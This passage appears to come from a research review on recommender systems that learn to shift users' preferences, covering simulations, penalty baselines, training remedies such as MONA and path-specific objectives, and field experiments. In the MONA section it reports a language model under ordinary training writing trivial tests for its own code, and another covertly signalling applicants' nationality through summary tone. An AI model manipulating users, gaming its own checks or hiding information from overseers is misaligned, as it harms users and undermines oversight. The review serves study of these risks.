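On the held-out records, the network predicted preferences almost as well as exact calculations that used the true rule for how users change. It also reproduced the natural drift of 1,000 users towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender drove users to the other peak, at 270°, and concentrated them there. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction but much less, an example of the drift that can occur without planning.

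### Scores with full knowledge of the users

In the first comparison, the researchers trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users, without the learned network, and scored them with the true rule for how users change. They treat the sum of the three terms as a better proxy for value to the user than engagement alone.

| | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
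|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system had the most engagement and the lowest sum. Users valued its items highly by the end, but would on balance have disliked them under their natural preferences. With the penalty, the long-horizon system had the highest sum by a wide margin. Its distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, which is negative because its items would have suited users' initial preferences slightly better than they suited their final ones.

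Carroll and colleagues report "slightly lower engagement" for this system, which understates the drop from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Its engagement was also 8% below the ordinary myopic system's, so a company that runs a myopic feed would lose clicks by switching to this system. Adding the penalty to the myopic system, however, increased its engagement from 5.71 to 6.20 and improved both other scores. The researchers describe the behaviour of penalized myopic systems as somewhat arbitrary, so this gain may not carry over to other settings.

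The ranking does not depend much on weighting the terms equally. With these figures, the penalized long-horizon system stays first as long as each baseline is weighted at least about 0.23 times as much as engagement. Below about 0.16 times, the unpenalized long-horizon system comes first. A company that cared only a little about preference shifts could therefore use the same figures to justify deploying the system that steers most.

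### Scores from the learned model

A real company would not have the true rule, so it would have to train its recommender on the learned model of users and score the result with the same kind of model. The next table compares the true and estimated sums for four long-horizon systems.

| System | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the simulated users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the simulated users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
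| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly rank both penalized systems above both unpenalized ones. They reverse the order of the two penalized systems, contrary to Carroll and colleagues' statement that the relative ordering stays the same, but this matters little because the two systems' scores are close.

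The errors on the harmful systems are more serious. The learned model overestimated both systems' scores, and its estimate for the worse one was more than twice the true value. A company that approved any system scoring above 7 would have approved one whose true score was 3.36.

Most of the error comes from the natural baseline. For the unpenalized system trained on the simulated users, the true value of its items under natural preferences was −1.09, but the estimate was 2.05. For the one trained on the learned model, the true value was −1.83 and the estimate was 1.48. Both estimates imply that users would have liked the items without the recommender's influence, when they would have disliked them.

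The same method had forecast the natural drift of a whole group's preferences well. Estimating what one steered person's preferences would otherwise have become is harder, and the network for that task did somewhat worse in the paper's tests. It also had no records from a system that pushed users steadily in one direction, which probably made those users look more ordinary than they were. If so, the method is least reliable for the policies that are most important to detect.

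The penalized system trained on the learned model of users came within about 3% of the one trained on the simulated users themselves. Engineers could therefore remove much of the steering without first testing a harmful policy on people, if their model of users was as good as this one.

### How much the high score proves

The penalized system scores highest on the sum it was trained to maximize. Its score of 16.05 shows that the training succeeded and that a recommender can do well on the two baselines while keeping most of its engagement. It is not independent evidence that users are better off. The researchers add that the resulting preferences look closer to the baselines when plotted, but the penalty already rewards doing well on those baselines, so this is largely the same evidence.

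With real users, researchers would not have the true preferences to compare with the estimates. They could check whether the model predicts choices, but different beliefs about someone's preferences can imply the same choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it caused no trouble in their experiments, but there they gave the network a suitable form for its estimates, and real preferences may not have such a convenient form.

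An error in the choice model can also make it look as if preferences shifted when they didn't. Suppose a user always values A at 1 more than B, and a slate offers both equally. With β at 1, the user picks A 73% of the time. Over some weeks, the user gets better at finding what they like on the site, so β rises to 2 and the share rises to 88%. If the model still holds β at 1, the user's estimated preference for A over B doubles, and the recommender would be penalized for that apparent change.

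To test this weakness, Carroll and colleagues gave the method a choice model with the wrong values of β. Its estimates remained close to the exact calculations, though larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately. Engineers could see this in real data, so they could try several versions and keep the most accurate. This would not help them choose between versions that predicted the same choices from different preferences.

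The researchers also chose a setting where steering users increases engagement. They started the users at 130°, made engagement highest at 270° and had preferences change by a rule that a recommender could exploit. They acknowledge that some real settings may not reward steering. Their simulated users also have to pick something from every slate and can't leave the platform. If users could leave, driving everyone to 270° might have produced less engagement, as in the models where people stop clicking when they notice their opinions drifting.

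### Choosing a baseline is a value judgement

Nothing in the simulation makes 80° better than 270°. The method treats a shift to 80° as natural because random recommendations lead users there. If the circle represented political views, the penalty would favour whatever position people drift to when they see a random sample of the platform's content.

A year later, Carroll, the lead author of the 2022 paper, objected to its method in a paper with Chan and colleagues. They argued that natural shifts might make users more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarized, and that the choice of baseline hides the judgement that such a change is acceptable. Being without a recommender can also mean several things, so the same policy could pass with one natural baseline and fail with another.

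Random recommendations are not neutral even in theory. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, interests grew without limit under a random recommender, and in other models random content polarizes a whole population. In these models, a system that kept close to natural shifts would imitate a harmful process.

A random feed also depends on what is in the library. If creators have spent years making alarming videos because the old recommender promoted them, a random sample will be alarming too. The baseline for judging the new recommender would then include the old one's influence.

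The initial baseline has a similar problem with time, because it uses preferences from the start of the record, which for many people comes long after they joined the platform. Both baselines can also penalize a policy for harmless changes. If a feed introduces someone to chess and they come to love it, their preferences will probably be far from both baselines, since random recommendations would seldom have shown them a game.

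Carroll and colleagues describe their list of safe shifts as incomplete. They expect the method to penalize some harmless policies and accept this. They intend a large distance as a reason to investigate a policy further, which is easier to defend than using it as a measure of harm. But a penalty in training automatically discourages policies with a large distance, before anyone has investigated them.

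### Measuring manipulation from where the user started

In *Understanding or Manipulation*, first posted in 2022, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied whether recommenders get more clicks by understanding people better or by exploiting their biases. They used the user's initial preferences as the only baseline. They defined a user's initial preference for an item as the probability that the user clicks on it when it appears alone, and the user's favourites as the items with the highest probabilities.

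In one of their simulations, a traveller chooses between forms of transport that differ in time and price, and favours a fast but expensive one. A cheaper option becomes more attractive when it appears next to a decoy that is slower and more expensive than it is. Putting the cheaper option and its decoy at the top of the list raised the average click rate from 25.6% to 26.4%, while the favourite's share of the clicks fell from 50% to 24%. The recommender gained from a bias in how people compare options, without changing what they would choose from a single-item slate.

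Zhu and colleagues combine the two effects in what they call a manipulation score. The comparison is a list that ranks items by the user's initial preferences. If F is the share of clicks that go to favourites and C is the click rate, the score is

exp(max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0}),

where F₀ and C₀ belong to the comparison list. A score of 1 means no manipulation. The authors say they want to capture only effective manipulation, which brings more clicks at the expense of favourites. But the formula adds the two parts, so either is enough to raise the score. A recommender that is simply bad at guessing people's favourites would also count as manipulative.

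A second measure, preference shift, applies over many rounds. It compares a user's current ranking of favourite items with the initial one, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. To test it, Zhu and colleagues used an existing simulator whose user model was trained on logs from games released by NetEase. They compared a policy that always ranks items by initial preferences with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize clicks.

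The click-maximizing policy had a preference shift of 0.77, and the policy that only followed initial preferences had a shift of 0.65. Most of the measured change therefore occurred even when the recommender gave people what they had liked from the start. The difference between the two policies, about 0.12, is a better estimate of how much pursuing clicks added. One of the paper's graphs uses one of these policies as the baseline instead of the fixed starting point.

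The experiment had no live users, so Zhu and colleagues go too far in concluding from it that real users can be manipulated. It shows that a model fitted to real logs responds to such recommendations in simulation, and part of that response may come from errors in the model. They also found that algorithms trained on records from a manipulative policy tended to copy its behaviour. In the simulated transport choices, the algorithm that could take account of the whole list copied it more readily than the one that treated each item separately. Training a new recommender on an old one's data could therefore pass on manipulation, even if the new one had no long horizon.

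Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that this approach equates manipulation with influence, because it treats any significant change in preference as manipulation. The criticism fits the second measure but applies less well to the manipulation score, which is based on how people choose from a particular list and can be high even when their preferences have not changed.

### Asking people how they want to change

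Users could help choose the baseline. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform ask people, for example, how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and that the recommender take the answer into account. If someone asked to become more interested in mathematics, the recommender would have permission to shift that preference, and penalizing the shift would work against the user.

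Such a question might cover people's meta-preferences, or their preferences about how preferences form, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Someone may be glad to end up liking classical music but object if a feed used subliminal techniques to get them there. Most people would accept reaching the same result by learning or by deliberately shaping their own character. Neither of Carroll and colleagues' distances measures this difference, because both compare only the preferences reached at each step, not how they were reached.

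Franklin and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the ideal behind natural shifts. Philosophers and economists often define a person's true interests as what they would want with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Carroll and colleagues use a similar ideal, a user who can process all content and controls their own development. But some people feel that their true preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives. The ideal that should count for a person therefore depends on their meta-preferences, so an engineer cannot choose one ideal for everybody.

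Survey answers can also be unreliable, because people may not report their preferences honestly and the wording of a question can influence the answer. Franklin and colleagues add that companies have largely stopped using users' ratings of content as a guide, because ratings predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. That is a good reason for a company that wants clicks, but a weaker one if the aim is to find out what people would endorse, since someone trying to scroll less will often keep scrolling.

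It is also hard to decide when to ask users about a change in their preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss asking people after a change whether they approve of it, and note that philosophers dispute whether a person's earlier and later selves can be compared. A user who has come to love alarming news may sincerely approve of the feed that produced the change. If a platform rewarded its recommender for that approval, the recommender could again increase its reward by changing the user. Asking before the change avoids this problem, but people are poor judges of tastes they don't yet have.

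Platforms would also have reasons to ignore the answers. A company that earns money from advertising would lose some of it by honoring a user's wish to spend less time on its site. Nor should it grant every wish, since some people might ask a feed to make them more hateful. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so somebody has to decide how much each counts.

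### Later proposals and real data

A limited search of 2025 and 2026 research found no study that applied the 2022 estimation method to a real platform's records, although companies may have tried it without publishing the results. In principle, the method needs only slates and choices, which platforms have. To check its forecasts, however, a company would have to show people different recommendations and measure how those people changed, as some field experiments have done.

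Researchers outside the companies have used simpler measures. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) evaluated Amazon's book recommendations with Barrier-to-Exit, which is higher when a recommender makes it harder for people to change their preferences. The paper tested whether Amazon's system had become more restrictive over time, on the theory that users who don't change are more predictable and more profitable. This is the opposite of the usual concern that recommenders change preferences, and a system that holds people's tastes in place would do well on Carroll and colleagues' initial baseline. The study was limited to a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's recommender receives.

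The closest recent theoretical successor is *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes a principle of "bounded influence". It also compares a user's preferences under a policy with those under a baseline policy, but it replaces the penalty with two limits, one on the shift in any single step and one on the total shift over a set period. A recommender that gradually gets someone used to short, fast videos might stay within the first limit but exceed the second.

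The advantage of a cap over a penalty is that no amount of engagement lets the system exceed it. In the A-and-C example, suppose the user's probability of clicking on A could rise by at most 0.1 in total from its value under the initial preferences. The system could then show C only once, however many rounds remained. A penalty with fixed weights that used only the initial baseline, and gave it less weight than engagement, would allow more showings as the number of rounds grew.

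But the proposal compares expected preferences, which can hide large changes. If a policy had an even chance of pushing a moderate user far to the left or equally far to the right, the user's expected position would stay in the centre, and the measured influence would be zero. According to the paper, the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so choosing one still requires a value judgement.

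*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which users, like Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's, react to drift in their opinions and can limit it themselves. They can undo the drift by using the platform less and less, but they end up giving up the platform altogether. They can also keep the drift below a chosen level while still clicking at a moderate rate. Limiting drift this way requires no cooperation from the platform, but users have to notice the drift, which is least likely when the influence is covert.

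Every limit or penalty depends on an estimate of preferences that nobody can observe, and any error in that estimate carries over into what the system learns to avoid. Some researchers have therefore tried to change the training, for instance with path-specific objectives, which leave a recommender's influence on preferences out of its reward.

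## Training methods that remove the incentive or hide it

Engineers can remove the incentive to change users' preferences by calculating the reward so that such changes no longer raise it. They can also hide the incentive by keeping the same reward but never crediting a recommendation for clicks on later ones. A hidden incentive is still present, and an outer loop that selects between systems may reveal it. Removal is more robust, but only if it covers every score engineers use to choose between systems. If a company trains on a corrected reward but picks the winner of its A/B tests by uncorrected clicks, the tests bring the incentive back.

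### Myopic training

Myopic training hides the incentive to change users' preferences, so a myopic system never shows C in the A-and-C example. This prevents planned steering, but preferences can still drift when the system shows the same topic repeatedly.

A myopic system can also exploit users within a single step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use clickbait as their example. Suppose a misleading headline gets a click with probability 0.6 and an honest one with probability 0.4, and each misleading headline lowers both probabilities by 0.1 in later rounds, to a minimum of zero. A myopic system chooses the misleading headline as long as anyone still clicks, and gets 2.1 expected clicks over ten rounds, compared with 4.0 from honest headlines. A long-horizon system would avoid clickbait until the last few rounds, because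 its training counts the later losses.

According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to make up for any reward it loses while influencing users. A platform that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might end up with a system that encourages addiction. The researchers conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

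It isn't always clear whether a system is myopic, either. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Watch time after a video depends on what the system shows next, so each retraining builds the system's own later choices into its predictions, even though picking the highest prediction looks myopic. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that repeated retraining of this kind converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, if the predictions are accurate enough. They add that changing conditions and the extra filtering on real platforms may weaken the effect.

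In the A-and-C example, this can happen after one retraining. Suppose engineers train a model on records of random recommendations to predict a user's total clicks over the remaining rounds, and the system shows the topic with the higher prediction. In round one, the model predicts 3.41 clicks if the system shows A and 3.40 if it shows C, so the first version shows A in that round and every later one. Engineers then retrain the model on this version's records, which include occasional trials of C. Showing C once and then A brings 4.6 clicks, compared with 4.0 for A alone, because the rest of the feed is no longer random. If the records contain enough trials, the second version shows C three times before switching to A, as a long-horizon system would.

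### Approval in place of later clicks

A truly myopic system also can't plan in useful ways, such as introducing a user to chess before showing full-length games. To keep some of this foresight, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which trains a system to maximize rᴵ + rᴬ at each step, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but its estimate must not depend on what the action led to.

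The researchers used the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that a system trained with MONA has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. They then ran the coding test Lindner described, in which a language model writes the test cases for its own solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial test cases and poor solutions. With MONA, the model scored lower on the reward the researchers measured but higher on a separate set of good tests.

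The incentive can return if approval is calculated from outcomes. In another experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loans using only the summaries. When the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result, the model being trained learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. By the same reasoning, an approval score based on a user's later clicks would restore the incentive to show C.

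The experiments did not involve users' preferences. On a real platform, the results would depend largely on who gives the approval and what they want to achieve. An editor who cares about users might approve the chess lesson and reject the frightening rumour, while one hired to increase next month's clicks might approve both. If users themselves give the approval, the system has an incentive to make its recommendations seem more useful than they are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent exploitation within a single step, such as a chatbot telling people what they want to hear. They don't recommend it for current systems, because it may reduce performance and the risks it addresses are still limited.

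### A fixed model of the user's preferences

Everitt and colleagues suggested removing the incentive by changing what counts as reward. Engineers train a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the system for the clicks the model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. In the A-and-C example, the frozen model always gives A a value of 0.4 and C a value of 0.1. Showing C then earns 0.3 less than showing A and doesn't increase later reward, so even a long-horizon system shows only A.

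The drawback is that people also change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics without prompting and clicks on political articles whenever they appear. The system keeps showing few of them because the old model gives them a low value. Engineers could update the model regularly, but they would then need to distinguish the user's own changes from those the feed caused.

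Kasirzadeh and Evans reach this proposal by asking which remedies for reward tampering could also protect users. In reward tampering, the scoring function has a hidden setting with an intended value, and a system gains by corrupting its own estimate of that value. In a recommender, the user's interests help determine which clicks occur, and so how the system's state changes from one step to the next, but the scoring function has no hidden setting to corrupt. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call user tampering a form of "transition tampering".

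Most of the remedies they examine assume that the hidden setting has no effect on the next state. A recommender can't meet this condition, because the user's interests affect the clicks it records. If engineers left all measures of past success out of the state, the system could no longer learn what people like. Only the fixed preference model avoids this assumption, and they do not regard it as a quick fix. The other remedies can't be applied as they stand, but this argument doesn't rule out a method that lets preferences affect clicks and blocks only the system's gain from changing them.

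### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a training method that removes an agent's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world. The paper defines a part of the world as delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm through it. Political beliefs may qualify, since designers have no agreed ranking of beliefs to reward and writing one down may be unethical.

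Their method calculates the reward for an action as if the delicate state had followed a natural course that the action could not affect. Let a be the action, ā a default action, π the policy for later steps, ε the chance events, and Z the delicate state. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action, the path-specific objective is

U_{π, a, Z_ā}(ε),

the total reward if the system takes action a but the delicate state takes the values it would have had after ā.

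For the first round of the A-and-C example, let Z be the user's preferences and ā be showing A. Showing C and then A nine times brings 4.6 expected clicks. The path-specific total is 3.7, because it is calculated using the preferences the user would have had if shown A first, which excludes the 0.9 clicks that come from changing those preferences. Showing A from the start brings 4.0, so the system no longer gains by showing C first.

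Designers can set the natural course of preferences by simulating a default policy they trust and using the preferences it would produce, by writing a rule for how preferences normally develop, or by holding preferences at their present value, as a frozen preference model does. All three require the same kind of value judgement as the baselines for penalizing induced shifts. Unlike a penalty, which a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh, the path-specific objective gives no credit for engagement that comes from changed preferences.

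#### The person on the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path.

An agent trained in the ordinary way barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns a reward of 10. The path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and calculates rewards as if the person stayed on the path. Under this assumption the short way earns nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. Subtracting 11 for barging would lower the ordinary agent's score to −1 and leave the path-specific agent's at 1. A designer could easily write that penalty here, but the method is meant for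 cases like political beliefs, where designers don't know what to penalize.

The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged the person by accident. When this put the person in the river, the agent took the short way, because it now used the person's new position as its starting point. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for barging. A recommender that updates its starting point like this could respond to a user who took up politics on their own, which a model frozen at sign-up could not do.

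But the agent has no incentive to pull the person out of the river. Likewise, a recommender that accidentally made someone afraid of crime would treat the fear as a new starting point and recommend whatever a frightened person clicks on.

#### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, with 2,000 steps of training. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service.

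The researchers changed only the score that population-based training used to rank the recommenders. They calculated each recommender's accuracy as if its users' preferences had followed a natural course, so making users more predictable did not improve a recommender's rank. They tried all three ways of defining that course: keeping the initial preferences, simulating a random recommender, and assuming that each user came to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step.

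Across 100 runs with different random starting points, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the simulated random recommender doing marginally better than the other two. The paper graphs the reduction but doesn't give a number. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end, apparently because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

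Users' preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often. A system with no incentive to change preferences can therefore still change them as a side effect of predicting clicks well. The same could happen if the content that currently interests a person most also tends to radicalize them.

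Indifference is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many sources already influence people, but they don't test this, and they admit that stability is hard to prove.

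The method is also limited in practice because experiments alone can't reveal the path-specific effect over more than one step. Designers can't show someone C and also observe how the same person would have clicked with the preferences A would have left them with. They can calculate the effect in a simulation, but on a real platform they would need a model of users and further assumptions about cause and effect.

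### Reward functions that change

Because side effects can matter so much, Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a broader idea of incentive than Everitt and colleagues. They say an objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes that person develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This includes changes that the system gains nothing from. They then ask which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve.

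Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic reward version adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's action can change both the state and θ, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The same event can therefore get different scores under the person's earlier and later reward functions.

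In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's current reward function gives conspiracy content −100 and inaction 10. After seeing conspiracy content, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and his new reward function gives that content 100 and inaction −100. He remains a conspiracy theorist as long as the system keeps showing him the content. The table applies the paper's eight objectives to two policies over three steps.

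| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | 300 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | −300 | 30 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | −300 | 30 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system must not alter their natural course | Not allowed | 30 |
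| Myopic reward | Current ones, counting one step only | −100 | 10 |
| Privileged reward, present Bob chosen | One set that designers choose | −300 | 30 |
| Privileged reward, later Bob chosen | One set that designers choose | 300 | −300 |
| ParetoUD | All sets, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Not allowed | Allowed |

A long-horizon recommender rewarded for clicks comes closest to optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A recommender optimizing either real-time reward or final reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under most of the other objectives it does not, which seems like the right outcome.

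But the paper then uses the same numbers for a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but she will be glad of them once she has more energy. Because the numbers are the same, an objective either helps Diana and radicalizes Bob or does neither. Privileged reward can avoid this, but only if designers decide separately for Diana and Bob which version of the person to trust. Some readers may think the trainer should respect Diana's current wishes, but that is also a judgement that can't be derived from the numbers.

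Bob's higher scores as a conspiracy theorist mean he is better off only if scores from different versions of a person are comparable. An example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues makes this doubtful. A person initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, the person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions would rather be left alone, yet real-time reward favours influence because the influenced person gives everything a higher score. A recommender could gain in the same way by making someone click more on everything.

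Scoring a system by a user's earlier preferences can also reward it for influencing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system rewarded according to his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then to stay one, although once he is a poet he rates this life at −10 per step. The natural shifts objective, which resembles a path-specific objective, leads to the same behavior.

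ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, allows influence only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. It would let a system help someone who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, if all the person's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst. In Bob's and Diana's cases, it permits only inaction.

These examples are small and use numbers the researchers chose, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail on a platform. The analysis also assumes that every reward function a person might have, and the effect of each action on it, is already known. Researchers studying a real feed would have to learn both from people whose preferences may change during the study.

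## Experiments on real people's preferences

A recommender can gain by changing its users only if recommendations change what people want and those people then click, watch or buy more. The simulations assumed both. Many experiments on real people have tested whether different recommendations change users, but few have checked whether the changed users are worth more to the platform.

These experiments also measure different outcomes. Exposure is what a person sees. Behaviour is what the person does, such as clicking, following an account or staying on the site. An attitude is an opinion or feeling reported in a survey. Preference, as the theoretical models use the word, is how likely the person is to choose each kind of content when it is available. If a feed fills up with crime news, a user will probably click on more of it just because there is more to click on. The same user may start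 saying in surveys that crime is a serious problem without wanting to read about it. To detect a change in preference, researchers have to give people different feeds, then offer everyone the same choices and compare what they pick.

### Displayed ratings in the laboratory

Some sites display a prediction of how much a user will like an item, such as four stars out of five. Adomavicius and his co-authors tested whether this prediction affects how much people say they liked the item. Their 2013 paper, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, describes three controlled laboratory experiments, two of them on television programmes. In these and later experiments, the researchers raised or lowered the prediction shown to participants, who then gave their own rating.

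*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which changing the displayed rating by one star moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared with films, television shows, songs and jokes. It also appeared when people rated something they had just watched, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, participants named their own price, up to 99 cents, for songs they had just sampled, and one extra star in the displayed rating raised that price by almost 20%.

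A system that displays ratings will therefore look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a film three stars, and the system displays four. If the person's rating moves by 0.35 of the gap, they give the film 3.35 stars, and the system's error falls from 1 star to 0.65. If the effect is always proportional, though, the error is smallest when the system displays its best estimate. A system scored on accuracy then has no incentive to inflate its predictions, but a system scored on sales does, because people pay more for a song when its displayed rating is a star higher.

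Altering a rating is still very different from learning which items to show. The researchers chose the alterations and measured their effect on the same item that carried the rating, and no algorithm gained from the changes. In the A-and-C example, the system chooses the item, and the effect appears later, in how the user responds to a different one. Adomavicius and colleagues also found that lists of recommended items had no discernible effect on people's ratings unless the lists displayed predicted ratings. Most feeds resemble the lists without ratings. According to the review, little research has examined whether the effect lasts even a day.

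### A month of opposing views

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender gains by showing partisans content from the other side, which makes them click more on content from their own side. Bail and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known field experiment on such exposure, reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They paid Democrats and Republicans who regularly used Twitter to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the opposing side. By the end, Republicans who followed the liberal account had become substantially more conservative in their views on policy. Democrats who followed the conservative account had become slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

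The simulation goes well beyond this result. Its left-wing and right-wing users respond in the same way, whereas Bail and colleagues found a clear effect only among Republicans. In the simulation, stronger views also lead to more clicks, but Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy. A Republican who moved to the right during the experiment may not have become more likely to click on a conservative article.

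### Replacing the feed during an election

Researchers have also changed what people see on the platforms they already use. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to feeds that showed the newest posts first for three months.

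The new feeds led people to spend substantially less time on the platforms. On both platforms, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The feeds did not significantly change political knowledge, polarization on issues or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

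A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much content 23,377 adult Facebook users saw from sources that shared their politics. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the researchers measured attitudes after the election, while the treatment was still in place. The researchers did not find that like-minded content was polarizing people.

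These null results are fairly precise. The Facebook experiments could detect effects on affective polarization of around 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). The blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* points out that the papers report estimates weighted to represent a broader population of US users, which are less precise than the unweighted results for the people who took part. Even so, changing the feed is unlikely to have had a large effect on these attitudes within the study period.

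A later criticism concerns the ordinary feed used as the comparison. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report that Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

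Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the study, the share under the usual algorithm would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This rough calculation probably overstates the correction, because the drop began around election day, almost six weeks into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also used a different definition of untrustworthy sources, and they note that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

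The criticism applies most directly to exposure, but it also affects how to interpret the null result on attitudes. For part of the study, the people who kept the algorithm had a milder version than usual, so the experiment can't show what three months of the usual version would have done.

The drop in time spent also doesn't show that the algorithm had changed anyone's preferences, because a feed that picks out popular posts can hold people's attention from the first day. To find out whether the algorithm had also changed what people wanted, the researchers would have had to put both groups back on the same feed and compare how they used it.

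### Reactions to posts and short sessions

Studies that measure attitudes right after people see the content have found clearer effects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, users read individual tweets and said after each one how they felt about their own political side and the other. Tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left them feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from the chronological timeline did. The audit leaves open whether such effects last, and a brief change in feeling may not change which posts a user chooses later.

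Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran naturalistic experiments with YouTube recommendations. They found that short exposure to a filter bubble, a feed that keeps offering content with the same slant, caused little polarization. This is evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations are enough to change someone's politics, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of watching slanted videos for years.

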